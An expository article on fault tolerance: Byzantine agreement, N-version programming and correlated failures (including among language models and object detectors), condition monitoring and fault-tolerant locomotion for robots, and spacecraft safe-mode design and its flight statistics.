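Computer A receives a speed of 10 from the sensor, but computer B reports having received 20. If B is faulty and the sensor is healthy, A must use 10. If instead the sensor is faulty and sent 10 to A and 20 to B, A receives the same messages, so it again uses 10. By the same reasoning, B uses 20, so two healthy computers act on different speeds.

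Adding a third computer, C, solves the problem. If the sensor sends 10 to two computers and 20 to the other, all three exchange their readings, end up with the same list and choose 10. If the sensor works but B is faulty, A and C each have two correct copies of the reading, which outnumber B's false one.

In general, tolerating $m$ Byzantine faults takes at least $3m + 1$ units, so tolerating two takes seven. If $3m$ units were enough, each of three computers could simulate $m$ of them, and together they would tolerate one fault, which is impossible. Signatures that can't be forged reduce the requirement, because B can no longer invent a reading of 20. If A sees both values with the sensor's valid signature, the sensor must be faulty, and both computers can switch to an agreed default. Three units are then enough for one fault.

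The number of units a machine needs to tolerate one fault depends on how the faulty unit fails. It needs two if the faulty unit goes silent, three if it sends the same wrong value to every recipient, and four if it may send different values to different recipients and the messages are unsigned.

### Separately written programs

Extra copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, as the loss of the Ariane 501 rocket showed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task to avoid this problem. The designers of the Space Shuttle's backup computer used a limited form of it. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, the other programs can outvote one that gives a wrong answer.

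Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), doubted that such mistakes would be unrelated. They noted that even separate hardware can share a weakness, citing an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

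Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision.

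Voting still reduced the failure rate about eighteenfold. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a later paper by Knight and Leveson, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs voting. However, based on the programs' individual failure rates, three voting together would have failed at a rate of only about 0.000001 if their failures had been independent.

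Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students. The critics argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual class project rather than proper N-version programming. They said the problem was small, the programs were tested too little and no development method was prescribed. They also cited an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six programs in six languages rarely contained identical faults.

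Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles team had counted faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which is what matters for voting. Different faults can cause failures on the same input. They added that the Los Angeles specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, although its development method was close to the one the critics favoured.

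This counters the claim that better methods had restored independence, but it doesn't show how much a stricter process would reduce shared failures. Nobody had compared the two approaches on the same problem. All these experiments also used students and fairly small programs.

Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued instead that three programs that give three different wrong answers shouldn't count as a failed system, since the system produces a wrong result only if a majority make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that producing no answer is also a failure. Which of them is right depends on the machine. Swedish railway engineers ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red if the results differed, so any disagreement led to a safe state. Knight and Leveson's definition is the right one for a fail-operational system, because it needs a correct answer.

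### Why independent teams fail together

David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$. The average chance that one program fails is $E[\theta]$, and the chance that two separately written programs both fail is

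$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be only $(E[\theta])^2$, where $\theta$ is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. The actual probability is higher by the variance of $\theta$, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic case, two programs therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

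For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and no program fails on the others. A single program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.01% of inputs, a hundred times the 0.0001% expected if their failures were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to teams that use different methods. If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under another, the teams' programs can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. It is therefore worth requiring teams to use different methods as well as keeping them apart.

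Choosing different tools doesn't guarantee such a difference. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

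Ron and colleagues also formed every possible trio from the 48 programs. Voting cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, which they present as strong evidence that the method is useful. That seems too generous, because one program caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48, and discarding it would have cut the average to about 173. Voting did limit the damage from the worst programs, since no trio failed more than 419 times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that cost used to be the main obstacle to writing many versions. Language models have now made extra versions cheap without making them independent.

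Knight and Leveson cite a limit of one failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years, for critical systems on airliners. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at such low failure rates. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would easily meet the limit if their failures were independent, but confirming by testing that they rarely fail together would take about as long as testing the finished system.

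### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

Designers can also combine neural networks that different companies built or trained. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

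The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This matters if one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

Forecasts follow a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If three models are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

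Evidence from object detectors is more relevant to cars. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. They report how often at least one detector in a pair was right and how often both were. From these figures one can calculate how often both were wrong, and the highest rate that independence would allow:

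| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | At most 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | At most 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | At most 3.9% |

The two YOLO detectors, which belong to the same family, were wrong at the same time about four times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, the ratio was about two. Using different designs helped, but all four detectors processed the same camera image, so an object that is hard to see in it is hard for all of them to detect. The results come from a single simulated town.

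Even when one detector is right, the car has to choose its answer over the others. In Nagao and Machida's test of five different detectors, at least one was right about 96% of the time, but the combined output was much less accurate. They scored it by mean average precision, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. When they kept only the detections reported by at least half of the detectors, four detectors together scored 0.609, barely above the 0.588 of the best single one. Adding a fifth, weaker detector lowered the score to 0.559.

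## Laboratory tests on robots with worn joints and broken legs

Most robots have no spare for a worn gearbox or a broken leg. A factory arm, for example, usually has only one motor and one gearbox per joint. Software can detect wear early enough for a technician to replace the part, or it can change how the robot moves. Researchers have tested early detection mostly on factory arms, and changes of movement mostly on legged robots.

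### How a joint shows its wear

Each joint of a factory arm contains a reducer, a compact gearbox that turns the motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement. As its teeth and bearings wear, their surfaces change, metal particles get into the grease and gaps open between the teeth. This changes the friction, so the motor needs a different torque to make the same movement. The motor's current changes too, because it is roughly proportional to the torque. A chipped tooth or pitted bearing also causes knocks at regular intervals, which an accelerometer on the joint can detect as vibration.

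Most factory robots measure only the angles and currents of their motors, and most of their mechanical parts have no sensors, according to *Condition monitoring and fault diagnosis of industrial robots* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers often add accelerometers, but the readings depend on where the sensor is mounted and how the arm is moving.

Motor data can be enough to detect a fault if the robot always makes the same movement. Lei and colleagues describe a heavy robot that shut down unexpectedly on a production line. Its joint torques were much higher than normal for the same movement, and when engineers took it apart they found a faulty motor brake. Lei and colleagues also review experiments in which software identified faulty motors and reducers from data sampled once a second. Many of these experiments used parts that were already faulty, so such slow sampling may work less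 well for detecting early wear.

### Self-test motions

A robot can make its readings comparable by repeating a fixed test movement from time to time. Uhlmann, Polte and Geisert (2020), in *Condition Monitoring Concept for Industrial Robots*, designed one for a large factory arm, the Comau NJ-110. The arm moves one axis at a time so that one joint's movement doesn't disturb another's readings. Each axis moves through its full range at constant speed in both directions. A fast test takes less production time, but wear must still show in the signal at that speed, so Uhlmann and colleagues recommend finding the best speed by experiment.

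Their software reduces the vibration in each direction to five statistics, including kurtosis, which rises when a signal contains occasional sharp peaks. A classifier then uses these statistics to estimate how worn the joint is. A similar self-test had already worked on machine tools. In two years of data from one machine, a statistic of the motor current began to climb about three months before technicians had to replace an axis. Uhlmann and colleagues had no worn parts for the robot arm and could check the classifier only on synthetic data, so they give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for real wear.

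Constant speed also makes friction easy to calculate. When a joint isn't accelerating, the motor's torque only has to balance gravity $g$ and friction $f$. Only friction reverses with the direction of movement, so at the same posture the torques for raising and lowering a load are

$$\tau_{\text{up}} = g + f, \qquad \tau_{\text{down}} = g - f$$

and half the difference between them is the friction. A joint that needs 24 newton metres to raise a load and 16 to lower it has a friction of 4. If the figures a month later are 25 and 15, the friction has risen to 5. The calculation assumes that friction is equally strong in both directions.

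The rise in friction may come from temperature or load instead of wear. Cold grease is thicker, and a joint heats up as it works, so its friction changes within a single shift. A heavier load presses the gear teeth together harder. Bittencourt and Axelsson (2014), in *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint*, measured friction at constant speed during accelerated wear tests. Unknown variations in temperature and load changed the friction more than the wear did.

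If a year of wear adds 0.5 newton metres of friction and warming the joint by 20 degrees removes 1.5, a robot tested cold at the start of the year and warm at the end would appear to have improved. Bittencourt and Axelsson therefore proposed a friction model that allows for temperature and load, so that software can use the difference between measured and predicted friction as a sign of wear. But Lei and colleagues point out that fitting such models means recording the joint's position, speed, load and temperature, and the temperature of its lubricant, all at once. Running the self-test after the same warm-up and with the same load is a simpler way to remove much of the variation.

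A self-test can also use the same movement when the robot's job changes. This is an advantage over monitoring the robot at work because, according to Lei and colleagues, most software that learns from examples needs adjustment or retraining when the arm gets a new movement.

### Why there are few records of real wear

Fault-detection software is hard to evaluate because worn robots are scarce. Lei and colleagues say that simulated component faults are still crude, often a simple pulse or ramp. Altering the commands to a real arm can imitate a weak motor, but not the irregular forces from a damaged reducer. Researchers can also fit an arm with a faulty part, either taken from a production line or damaged on purpose. The damage is then real, but the test shows only whether the software can distinguish a bad part from a good one, not how early it would have detected the change.

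Researchers can record the change through accelerated ageing, but this takes at least three months for a whole robot. They can wear out a single reducer in a few days by increasing its load. Since load itself affects friction, and heavy loading may damage a part differently from ordinary use, the results may not carry over to a robot in a factory.

Natural wear takes longer still. Lei and colleagues cite a study that followed 26 robots on production lines for over four years, during which 13 had gearbox failures. This is an unusually good record, but it is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if a monitor had flagged all 13 failing robots and none of the 13 healthy ones, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a factory with 500 healthy robots would inspect about 100 of them unnecessarily. Garcia and colleagues could measure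 a very low false-alarm rate only because they simulated their arms and could generate as many healthy runs as they needed.

### Recovering from a broken leg

Early detection helps little when a leg snaps or when nobody can reach the robot to repair it. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that could walk again after losing part of a leg. Its software started with no description of how the robot's parts were connected and inferred this from the robot's movements.

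The robot made a movement while its sensors recorded how its body tilted. The software searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way, and kept several as candidates. It then looked for a new movement for which the candidates' predicted tilts differed most. For example, if one candidate had a complete rear leg and another had only a stump, pushing down with that leg would tilt the first much more than the second, so the real robot's response would count against one of them. After 16 movements, the software searched in simulation for a way to make the best candidate walk, and the real robot then tried it.

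When the experimenters removed part of a leg, the readings no longer matched the model. The software revised the model and searched for a gait that suited the damaged body. The robot needed to make few physical movements, but recovery wasn't quick because the software had to search through many simulated bodies and gaits between movements.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret did most of the search for gaits before the robot was damaged. They used a simulation of an undamaged six-legged robot to build a map of about 13,000 gaits. The map sorted the gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, and stored the fastest gait found for each pattern.

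After an injury, the robot tries a gait that the map rates highly. If the map predicts 0.30 metres per second and the robot reaches only 0.05, the software lowers its predictions for similar gaits, which probably rely on the same broken leg, and the robot tries a different kind. The search stops when the fastest gait tried so far reaches at least 90% of the highest speed the software still predicts for any other gait. If the fastest gait so far reached 0.25 metres per second and the highest remaining prediction is 0.27, the robot keeps that gait.

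The robot recovered from five kinds of leg damage in less than two minutes, not counting the long computation needed to build the map. The same method worked on a robot arm with 14 kinds of joint damage. The method assumes that the robot can survive a few bad attempts. A low robot with six legs usually can, but a tall or heavy one may fall on its first attempt.

### Walking with a failed motor

More recent controllers are meant to respond before the robot falls. Engineers train them by reinforcement learning, in which thousands of simulated robots try out movements and an algorithm adjusts the controller to increase a numerical reward, such as one for keeping to a commanded speed. The simulator weakens or disables motors during training so that the controller can learn to compensate for such faults before it runs on a real robot.

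Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a controller for Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot. They argue that a heavy robot can't rely on the rapid corrective steps that keep a light one upright, because its motors have less strength to spare. Their controller therefore adjusts step timing as well as joint angles. After a knee motor loses power, Kyon walks on its other three legs, standing alternately on one leg and on two. The controller speeds up the stepping rhythm when only one leg supports the body and slows it when two do.

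In the main simulated test, 1,024 robots walked over stepped terrain for 25 seconds, and each lost power in one randomly chosen joint after five seconds. Gravina and colleagues compared their controller with two simplified versions and with one that received the true state of every joint. The full version performed closest to the one with perfect information, and knee faults were generally the hardest to handle. In a separate test on flat ground, a controller without adjustable timing switched to three legs like the full version, but its feet touched the ground more erratically and its joints moved less smoothly. The real Kyon kept walking on flat ground after a knee motor lost power, but this was a demonstration without a success rate.

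*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, by Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), describes a different controller for the Go2, a much smaller four-legged robot made by Unitree. One neural network diagnoses which legs have failed, and the controller then activates a part of itself, called an expert, that was trained for that condition. The four experts cover a healthy robot, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg and two failed hind legs. They are separate because the movements have little in common. A healthy Go2 trots, while one with two failed hind legs has to drag its body.

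Turrisi and colleagues compared this design with a single network on 8,192 simulated robots. The two performed about equally well on healthy robots, but the experts earned more reward after faults, especially when both hind legs had failed. This comparison somewhat favours the experts, because four of them together can store more than one network of the same size. Experts with 32 units per layer did about as well as a single network with 128. In another demonstration, a real Go2 crossed rocks on three legs and dragged itself over flat ground with both hind legs switched off.

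*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best physical evidence, from a Go2 robot with an arm on its back. The arm makes a fault more dangerous because the robot tilts its body to help the arm reach, and may put its weight on the failed leg. One network estimates which of the 12 leg joints is faulty. In a simulated example, it settled on the right joint about 0.05 seconds after the fault began. A second network then changes any posture that would put too much weight on the bad leg. In one simulated reach, this reduced the leg's share of the weight from 30% to 20%.

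In 1,000 simulated trials with a joint that had lost all its torque, the robot stayed upright 81% of the time on average. Robo-Duet, an existing controller with no special provision for faults, managed 29%. Zhong and colleagues then had the real robot pick up an object from the ground and place it on a table, with 20 trials for each combination of table height and fault:

| Table height | Motor weakened | Motor without torque | Joint locked |
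|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20 upright, 19 placed | 20 upright, 18 placed | 19 upright, 16 placed |
| 75 cm | 20 upright, 18 placed | 19 upright, 16 placed | 17 upright, 14 placed |
| 90 cm | 19 upright, 16 placed | 16 upright, 13 placed | 14 upright, 9 placed |

The locked joints are the most interesting case because the controller had trained only on weakened motors. At 90 centimetres the robot stayed upright in 14 of 20 trials, which Zhong and colleagues call a guaranteed survival rate of 70%. Twenty trials can't guarantee that rate, because the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. They also didn't test another controller for comparison in the physical trials.

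In five of those 14 trials, the robot stayed upright but did not place the object. Zhong and colleagues explain that the software limits how far the body may tilt, so the robot leaves some tasks unfinished to avoid falling. This is self-protection in the ordinary engineering sense, and the designers chose to put avoiding falls ahead of finishing the task.

A yes-or-no diagnosis is too coarse for a weakened joint or a muddy lidar. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) describes a network that estimates each joint's health, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the last ten time steps. The network passes these values to the controller, which can then rely more on the healthier joints.

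Zhang and colleagues tested their controller, which is given health values, only in simulation, on three kinds of walking robot and a robot arm. On flat ground, the two-legged robot Cassie earned an average reward of 14.9 with a standard controller, 16.9 with one trained on faults but given no health values, and 52.1 with theirs. The arm's success rate at stacking cubes rose from 12% with the standard controller to 27% with theirs. They also report a 928% improvement for Cassie with six to eight degraded joints, but this is mostly because the standard controller scored close to zero. Their controller beat the standard one in 84% of the fault conditions for Cassie and 82% for the arm.

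### Does the controller need a diagnosis?

Bongard's software had to work out what the damaged body looked like before the robot could walk again, while Cully's only had to find a gait that worked. The 2026 studies divide in a similar way. Turrisi, Zhong and Zhang all use a network to identify which joints or legs are faulty. Gravina's controller condenses the last three sets of sensor readings, which span 0.04 seconds, into 32 numbers that don't correspond to particular joints. The readings include the difference between each joint's commanded and measured angle, a simple residual that gives the controller evidence of the fault even though it never explicitly identifies it.

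Zhong and colleagues report the best evidence that an explicit diagnosis helps. When they removed the fault estimate from the leg controller, survival after a complete loss of torque fell from 81% to 53%. The controller presumably still received 30 time steps of motion history, so the history alone wasn't enough. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that replacing the separate health values with a single number for the whole robot cut performance to 82% of the full version's.

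Their comparison with a controller that had no health values is less convincing, because removing the network that estimates health also removed the ten-step history it used. Gravina and colleagues found that a controller improves greatly when it receives two consecutive sets of readings instead of one, and only slightly with more. Some of Cassie's improvement may therefore come from the history rather than the health estimates.

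Both approaches also learn from known faults. During training, Gravina's controller learns to reproduce the output of a second network that receives the true state of every joint, but it doesn't have to report the faults. Zhong's controller had no such training when it lost its fault estimate, which may be why it did so badly. None of these studies tests both designs with the same robot, motion history and training information, so they don't establish that having the controller report the fault makes a robot walk better.

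An implicit estimate is probably enough to keep a robot upright in many cases. The controller has to predict how the leg will respond, and a weak motor and a stiff gearbox may require much the same compensation. A mistaken explicit diagnosis can also do harm, because it would make Turrisi's controller activate the wrong expert. But other tasks often require an explicit diagnosis. Zhong's software uses one to choose a safe posture, and a technician has to know which joint to replace.

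### How the experimenters create the faults

Most of these faults exist only in software. Gravina and colleagues disable a joint by scaling down the torque command, both in the simulator and on the real Kyon. The physical test shows that the controller works on a real robot, but only with the same kind of fault as in training. A broken gear might instead slip and catch, or jam halfway through a step. In the physical tests, only Zhong's locked joints differ in kind from the faults used in training.

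"Failed" also means different things in different studies. Kyon's failed joint swings freely. For Cassie and the Go2, Zhang and colleagues scale down the joint's target angle instead of its torque, so a joint with a health of zero is still driven toward its default position and can still support weight. Their results can't be compared directly with those for Kyon.

The faults are also simpler than natural wear. Zhong and Gravina disable one joint at a time. Zhang and colleagues degrade up to eight at once, but they usually keep the damage constant throughout a trial and leave gradual change for future work. A controller that works with a motor fixed at 30% of its strength may not work with one that weakens as it heats up and recovers as it cools.

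The trials are also too short to show how extra load affects the healthy legs. When Kyon stands on four legs, each supports about 17 kilograms on average, and on three legs each supports about 23. Zhong and colleagues warn that sustained loads can overheat motors and degrade joints, but a 25-second walk can't show how soon this would cause a second failure. To find out, researchers would have to keep a robot walking on three legs until something else broke, and such run-to-failure records are scarce even for factory arms.

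## How spacecraft handle faults, and what their flight records show

Spacecraft have the long operating records that walking robots lack. Some have worked for decades without a technician touching them, and their operators have logged many of their faults. Distance also forces spacecraft to handle some faults alone. A radio signal took about three hours to travel to the Cassini probe at Saturn and back. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, gives the example of a valve that fails to close while a craft repressurises its fuel tanks. The pressure could become catastrophic before the first reading arrived on Earth.

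The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, automates only some fault responses. Morgan's rule is that onboard software should respond to a fault only when people on the ground can't do so in time. Either way, the ground team diagnoses the cause and restores normal operation.

### Spare units and corrected memory

Cassini carried two main computers, two of each main radio unit and three antennas. Engineers often cross-strap duplicate units, which means wiring them so that either computer can work with either radio. Suppose a craft has two computers and two radios, and each unit works with probability 0.9. If each computer can use only its own radio, the craft needs one complete pair, and it fails with probability $(1-0.9^2)^2$, or 3.6%. With cross-strapping it needs any one computer and any one radio, and the chance of failure falls to 2.0%. This calculation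 assumes that faults are independent and that the switches never fail. A real connection between the two sides can also carry a fault from one to the other.

Radiation causes many temporary faults by flipping bits in memory. Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits beside each word of data, and seven are enough for a 32-bit word. Each check bit records whether a different selection of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. After a flip, the check bits that cover the changed bit no longer match, and the combination of mismatches shows which bit flipped. If two bits in the same word flip, the memory can detect the error but not correct it. Many craft therefore run a memory scrubber, a routine that reads through the memory and corrects single errors before a second one can occur in the same word.

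Other faults need a larger response, so engineers arrange fault protection in layers. A watchdog timer restarts a computer whose software has stopped. A device's own routine may switch it off and on again or replace it with a spare. Software for the whole craft acts only if the problem persists. Morgan explains that some monitors wait through several consecutive alarms so that a lower-level monitor can detect the fault first. When a cosmic ray switched off Cassini's radio amplifier in 2007, the amplifier's own fault protection ran three times and brought in the spare, and the craft also entered safe mode.

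Cosmic rays could trip any of Cassini's 192 electronic power switches, and had done so 33 times when Morgan wrote. Engineers added a routine that checks one switch per second and acts if it finds the same switch tripped on three consecutive passes. Since a full pass takes 192 seconds, the routine takes between six and ten minutes to respond. That is fast enough for an instrument that is slowly cooling but far too slow for a car.

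### What happens in safe mode

Safe mode is the general response to faults that the lower layers can't resolve. The software stops the current sequence of commands, which may have caused the problem. It switches off instruments and other non-essential equipment to save power, and turns the spacecraft so that it stays at a safe temperature. It then sets up a radio link, usually through a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam can reach Earth without accurate pointing. Cassini's designers required the spacecraft to remain stable in this state for two weeks while engineers worked out what had happened.

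The safe-mode link is very slow. Cassini's ran at 5 bits per second, so sending a million bits would take 55 hours. This became a problem at Saturn, where Cassini had to correct its course three times on each orbit and a long recovery could have taken it off its planned path. Engineers added a step that switched to the high-gain antenna an hour after safe mode began. The switch raised the rate to 1,896 bits per second, so the same data would take nine minutes.

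A sudden loss of power needs separate protection, because the computer that runs the safe-mode software loses power too. If one of Cassini's three nuclear generators short-circuited and the voltage stayed low, a monitor in the power system would isolate all three generators and cut off non-essential equipment. It would restore a stable voltage and switch the essential equipment back on. Once the main computer was running, it would reconnect the healthy generators and start safe mode.

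In safe mode, a spacecraft protects itself by keeping its hardware powered and at a tolerable temperature. But Morgan's guiding principle is that the craft must remain commandable after any anomaly. A craft that protected its hardware by rejecting its operators' commands would fail at the main purpose of safe mode.

### Searching for contact with Earth

A spacecraft that can't receive commands may have no other sign of a fault. Its receiver may have failed, or an earlier command may have switched the receiver off by mistake. Engineers therefore include a command-loss timer, which counts down continuously and restarts whenever a command arrives. On Cassini the countdown lasted several days. When it reached zero, the software responded as if a fault was blocking communication and began to change the craft's configuration.

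It first selected a different oscillator for the radio, entered safe mode and pointed the high-gain antenna at the Sun, which is in nearly the same direction as Earth when seen from Saturn. It then waited 15 hours for a command. If none came, it replaced one radio unit after another with its spare, pausing for five to seven hours each time so that engineers could try the new combination. After about five days and 20 hours, it switched to the other main computer, which restarted the search. The search would continue until a command arrived, and the craft would then keep the configuration that had worked.

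The timer can endanger a spacecraft if the restart it triggers goes wrong. In October 2014 NASA tested it on STEREO-B, a probe observing the Sun, to prepare for several months when the Sun would block communication. The timer restarted the craft as planned, but a rotation sensor then apparently gave false readings, and the craft began to spin. Operators lost contact, and NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions* lists STEREO-B.

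### Events that can't be interrupted

Safe mode works only if the craft can wait for help from Earth. A probe arriving at a planet must fire its engine at the right point to enter orbit. If safe mode stopped the engine, the probe would fly past the planet long before engineers could intervene. A lander descending towards the surface has even less time.

Under JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), fault protection should put the craft in a safe, commandable state "except during critical event periods". Morgan describes software flags that let the ground team disable individual monitors and responses when they don't suit a particular event.

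Suppose an engine's temperature sensor raises an alarm halfway through an orbit-insertion burn. Switching the engine off would usually protect it with little effect on the mission, but during the burn it might save the engine and lose the mission. It is better to continue, or to switch to a second engine and finish the burn. The craft is therefore fail-safe during cruise but has to be fail-operational for the few minutes or hours of the burn.

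### Computers on crewed spacecraft

A crewed launch or landing also can't stop halfway. The Space Shuttle flew with five computers of the same model. During launch and landing, four ran identical software and compared their results. Each sent its own command to the hydraulic actuators that moved the control surfaces, and at the actuators three correct commands could overpower a wrong one. The crew could then switch off the computer that disagreed.

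NASA guarded against a mistake in the shared software by loading the fifth computer with a simpler backup program, which Rockwell wrote separately from IBM's main software. The crew could hand control to the backup by pressing a button, but they never had to in 135 missions, so the missions provide no direct evidence of how well it would have controlled a shuttle whose main software had failed.

The backup computer delayed the first Space Shuttle launch, in April 1981. John Garman, a NASA software manager, explained the cause in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981). The main computers and the backup were all working, but the fault was in the link between them. The backup had to monitor the main computers to stay ready to take over, and a small timing error at start-up had left them out of step with it. The error had about a 1 in 67 chance of occurring each time the computers started.

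Orion, NASA's capsule for flights to the Moon, relies less on voting. It has four flight-control modules, each with two processors that perform the same calculation. If their results differ, the module stops sending commands and another takes over. This design uses twice as many processors, but a module that makes an error usually sends nothing instead of a wrong command, which is easier for the rest of the system to handle. Like the Shuttle, Orion has separately written backup software, but Orion's runs on a different type of computer.

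A silent module may recover after a restart, so the remaining danger is that several modules are out at once. Reistle and Hamlin (2026), in *Modeling of Radiation Effects on Spacecraft Hardware*, describe a NASA model of such brief, radiation-induced upsets. Suppose two computers each restart once, at a random time, during a ten-day flight, and a restart takes 20 seconds. Their outages overlap if they begin within 20 seconds of each other, and the probability of that is about 1 in 22,000. A solar storm would make an overlap more likely because it raises the upset rate of both computers at the same time.

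### Remote Agent diagnoses a spacecraft

Conventional fault protection mostly uses a prepared response for each anticipated fault. Remote Agent, which NASA ran on the probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999, generated its own diagnoses and plans. Its diagnostic program, Livingstone, used consistency-based diagnosis with a model of how the spacecraft's parts behave when healthy and when faulty. After finding the most probable faults, it could search for a repair.

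Engineers tested Remote Agent by feeding it simulated faults. It restarted an electronics unit that had stopped responding, and ignored a sensor's false report that a device had changed state. When a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, it switched to a control mode that didn't need that thruster. The test showed that the reasoning worked on a real spacecraft's computer, but it included no faults that the designers had left out of the model, so it didn't show how Remote Agent would have handled one.

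Remote Agent itself had one such fault about a day into the experiment, when it failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule. Two parts of its program were each waiting for the other, so neither could continue. Livingstone could not diagnose this because its model described the craft's hardware but not Remote Agent's own software. Engineers on the ground noticed that the engine had not been turned off, stopped the program and traced the fault. They decided it was very unlikely to recur and completed the remaining tests without correcting it.

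The fault depended on an unlucky sequence of events a fraction of a second apart, which ordinary testing had never produced. Before the flight, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked one part of Remote Agent with a program that searches through possible sequences of events, and had found a mistake of the same kind. The mistake that stopped the experiment was in a part they hadn't checked this way.

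### How often spacecraft enter safe mode

Travis Imken and colleagues at JPL collected the largest record of safe-mode events, 240 from 21 craft, for *Modeling Spacecraft Safe Mode Events* (2018). The record begins with Galileo, which NASA launched in 1989. *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018) fits curves to the same data and estimates that a craft has about an 80% chance of entering safe mode within 400 days of its launch or its previous event. *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (Gereshes, 2019), a blog post based on Imken's curves, gives a 60% chance within 200 days. The average gap between events works out at about eight months.

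If the risk were constant, a 60% chance in 200 days would imply 84% in 400. The slightly lower figure suggests that the risk falls as time passes without an event. But the risk can appear to fall even if it is constant for each craft. If some craft have many events and others few, the reliable ones account for most of the long gaps.

Cassini's record suggests that the craft do differ this much. Morgan lists six safe-mode events for Cassini between its launch in October 1997 and November 2010. At an average of one every eight months, it would have had about 19. Pujari's curves nevertheless combine all events as if they came from one population. They also leave out the time after each mission's last event, which makes events look somewhat more frequent than they are.

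For recovery times, Pujari preferred a mixture of a slow group and a fast group. The chance that a craft is still in safe mode after $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = 0.41\,e^{-(t/148)^{1.15}} + 0.59\,e^{-(t/47.5)^{1.53}}$$

with rounded parameters. Pujari states that this curve gives a 74.5% chance of recovery within 72 hours. The formula, however, gives 65% at 72 hours and reaches 74.5% at 96, so the stated time is probably a slip. The average recovery takes about three and a half days. Combined with an eight-month gap, this means that a typical craft spends a little over 1% of its flight in safe mode.

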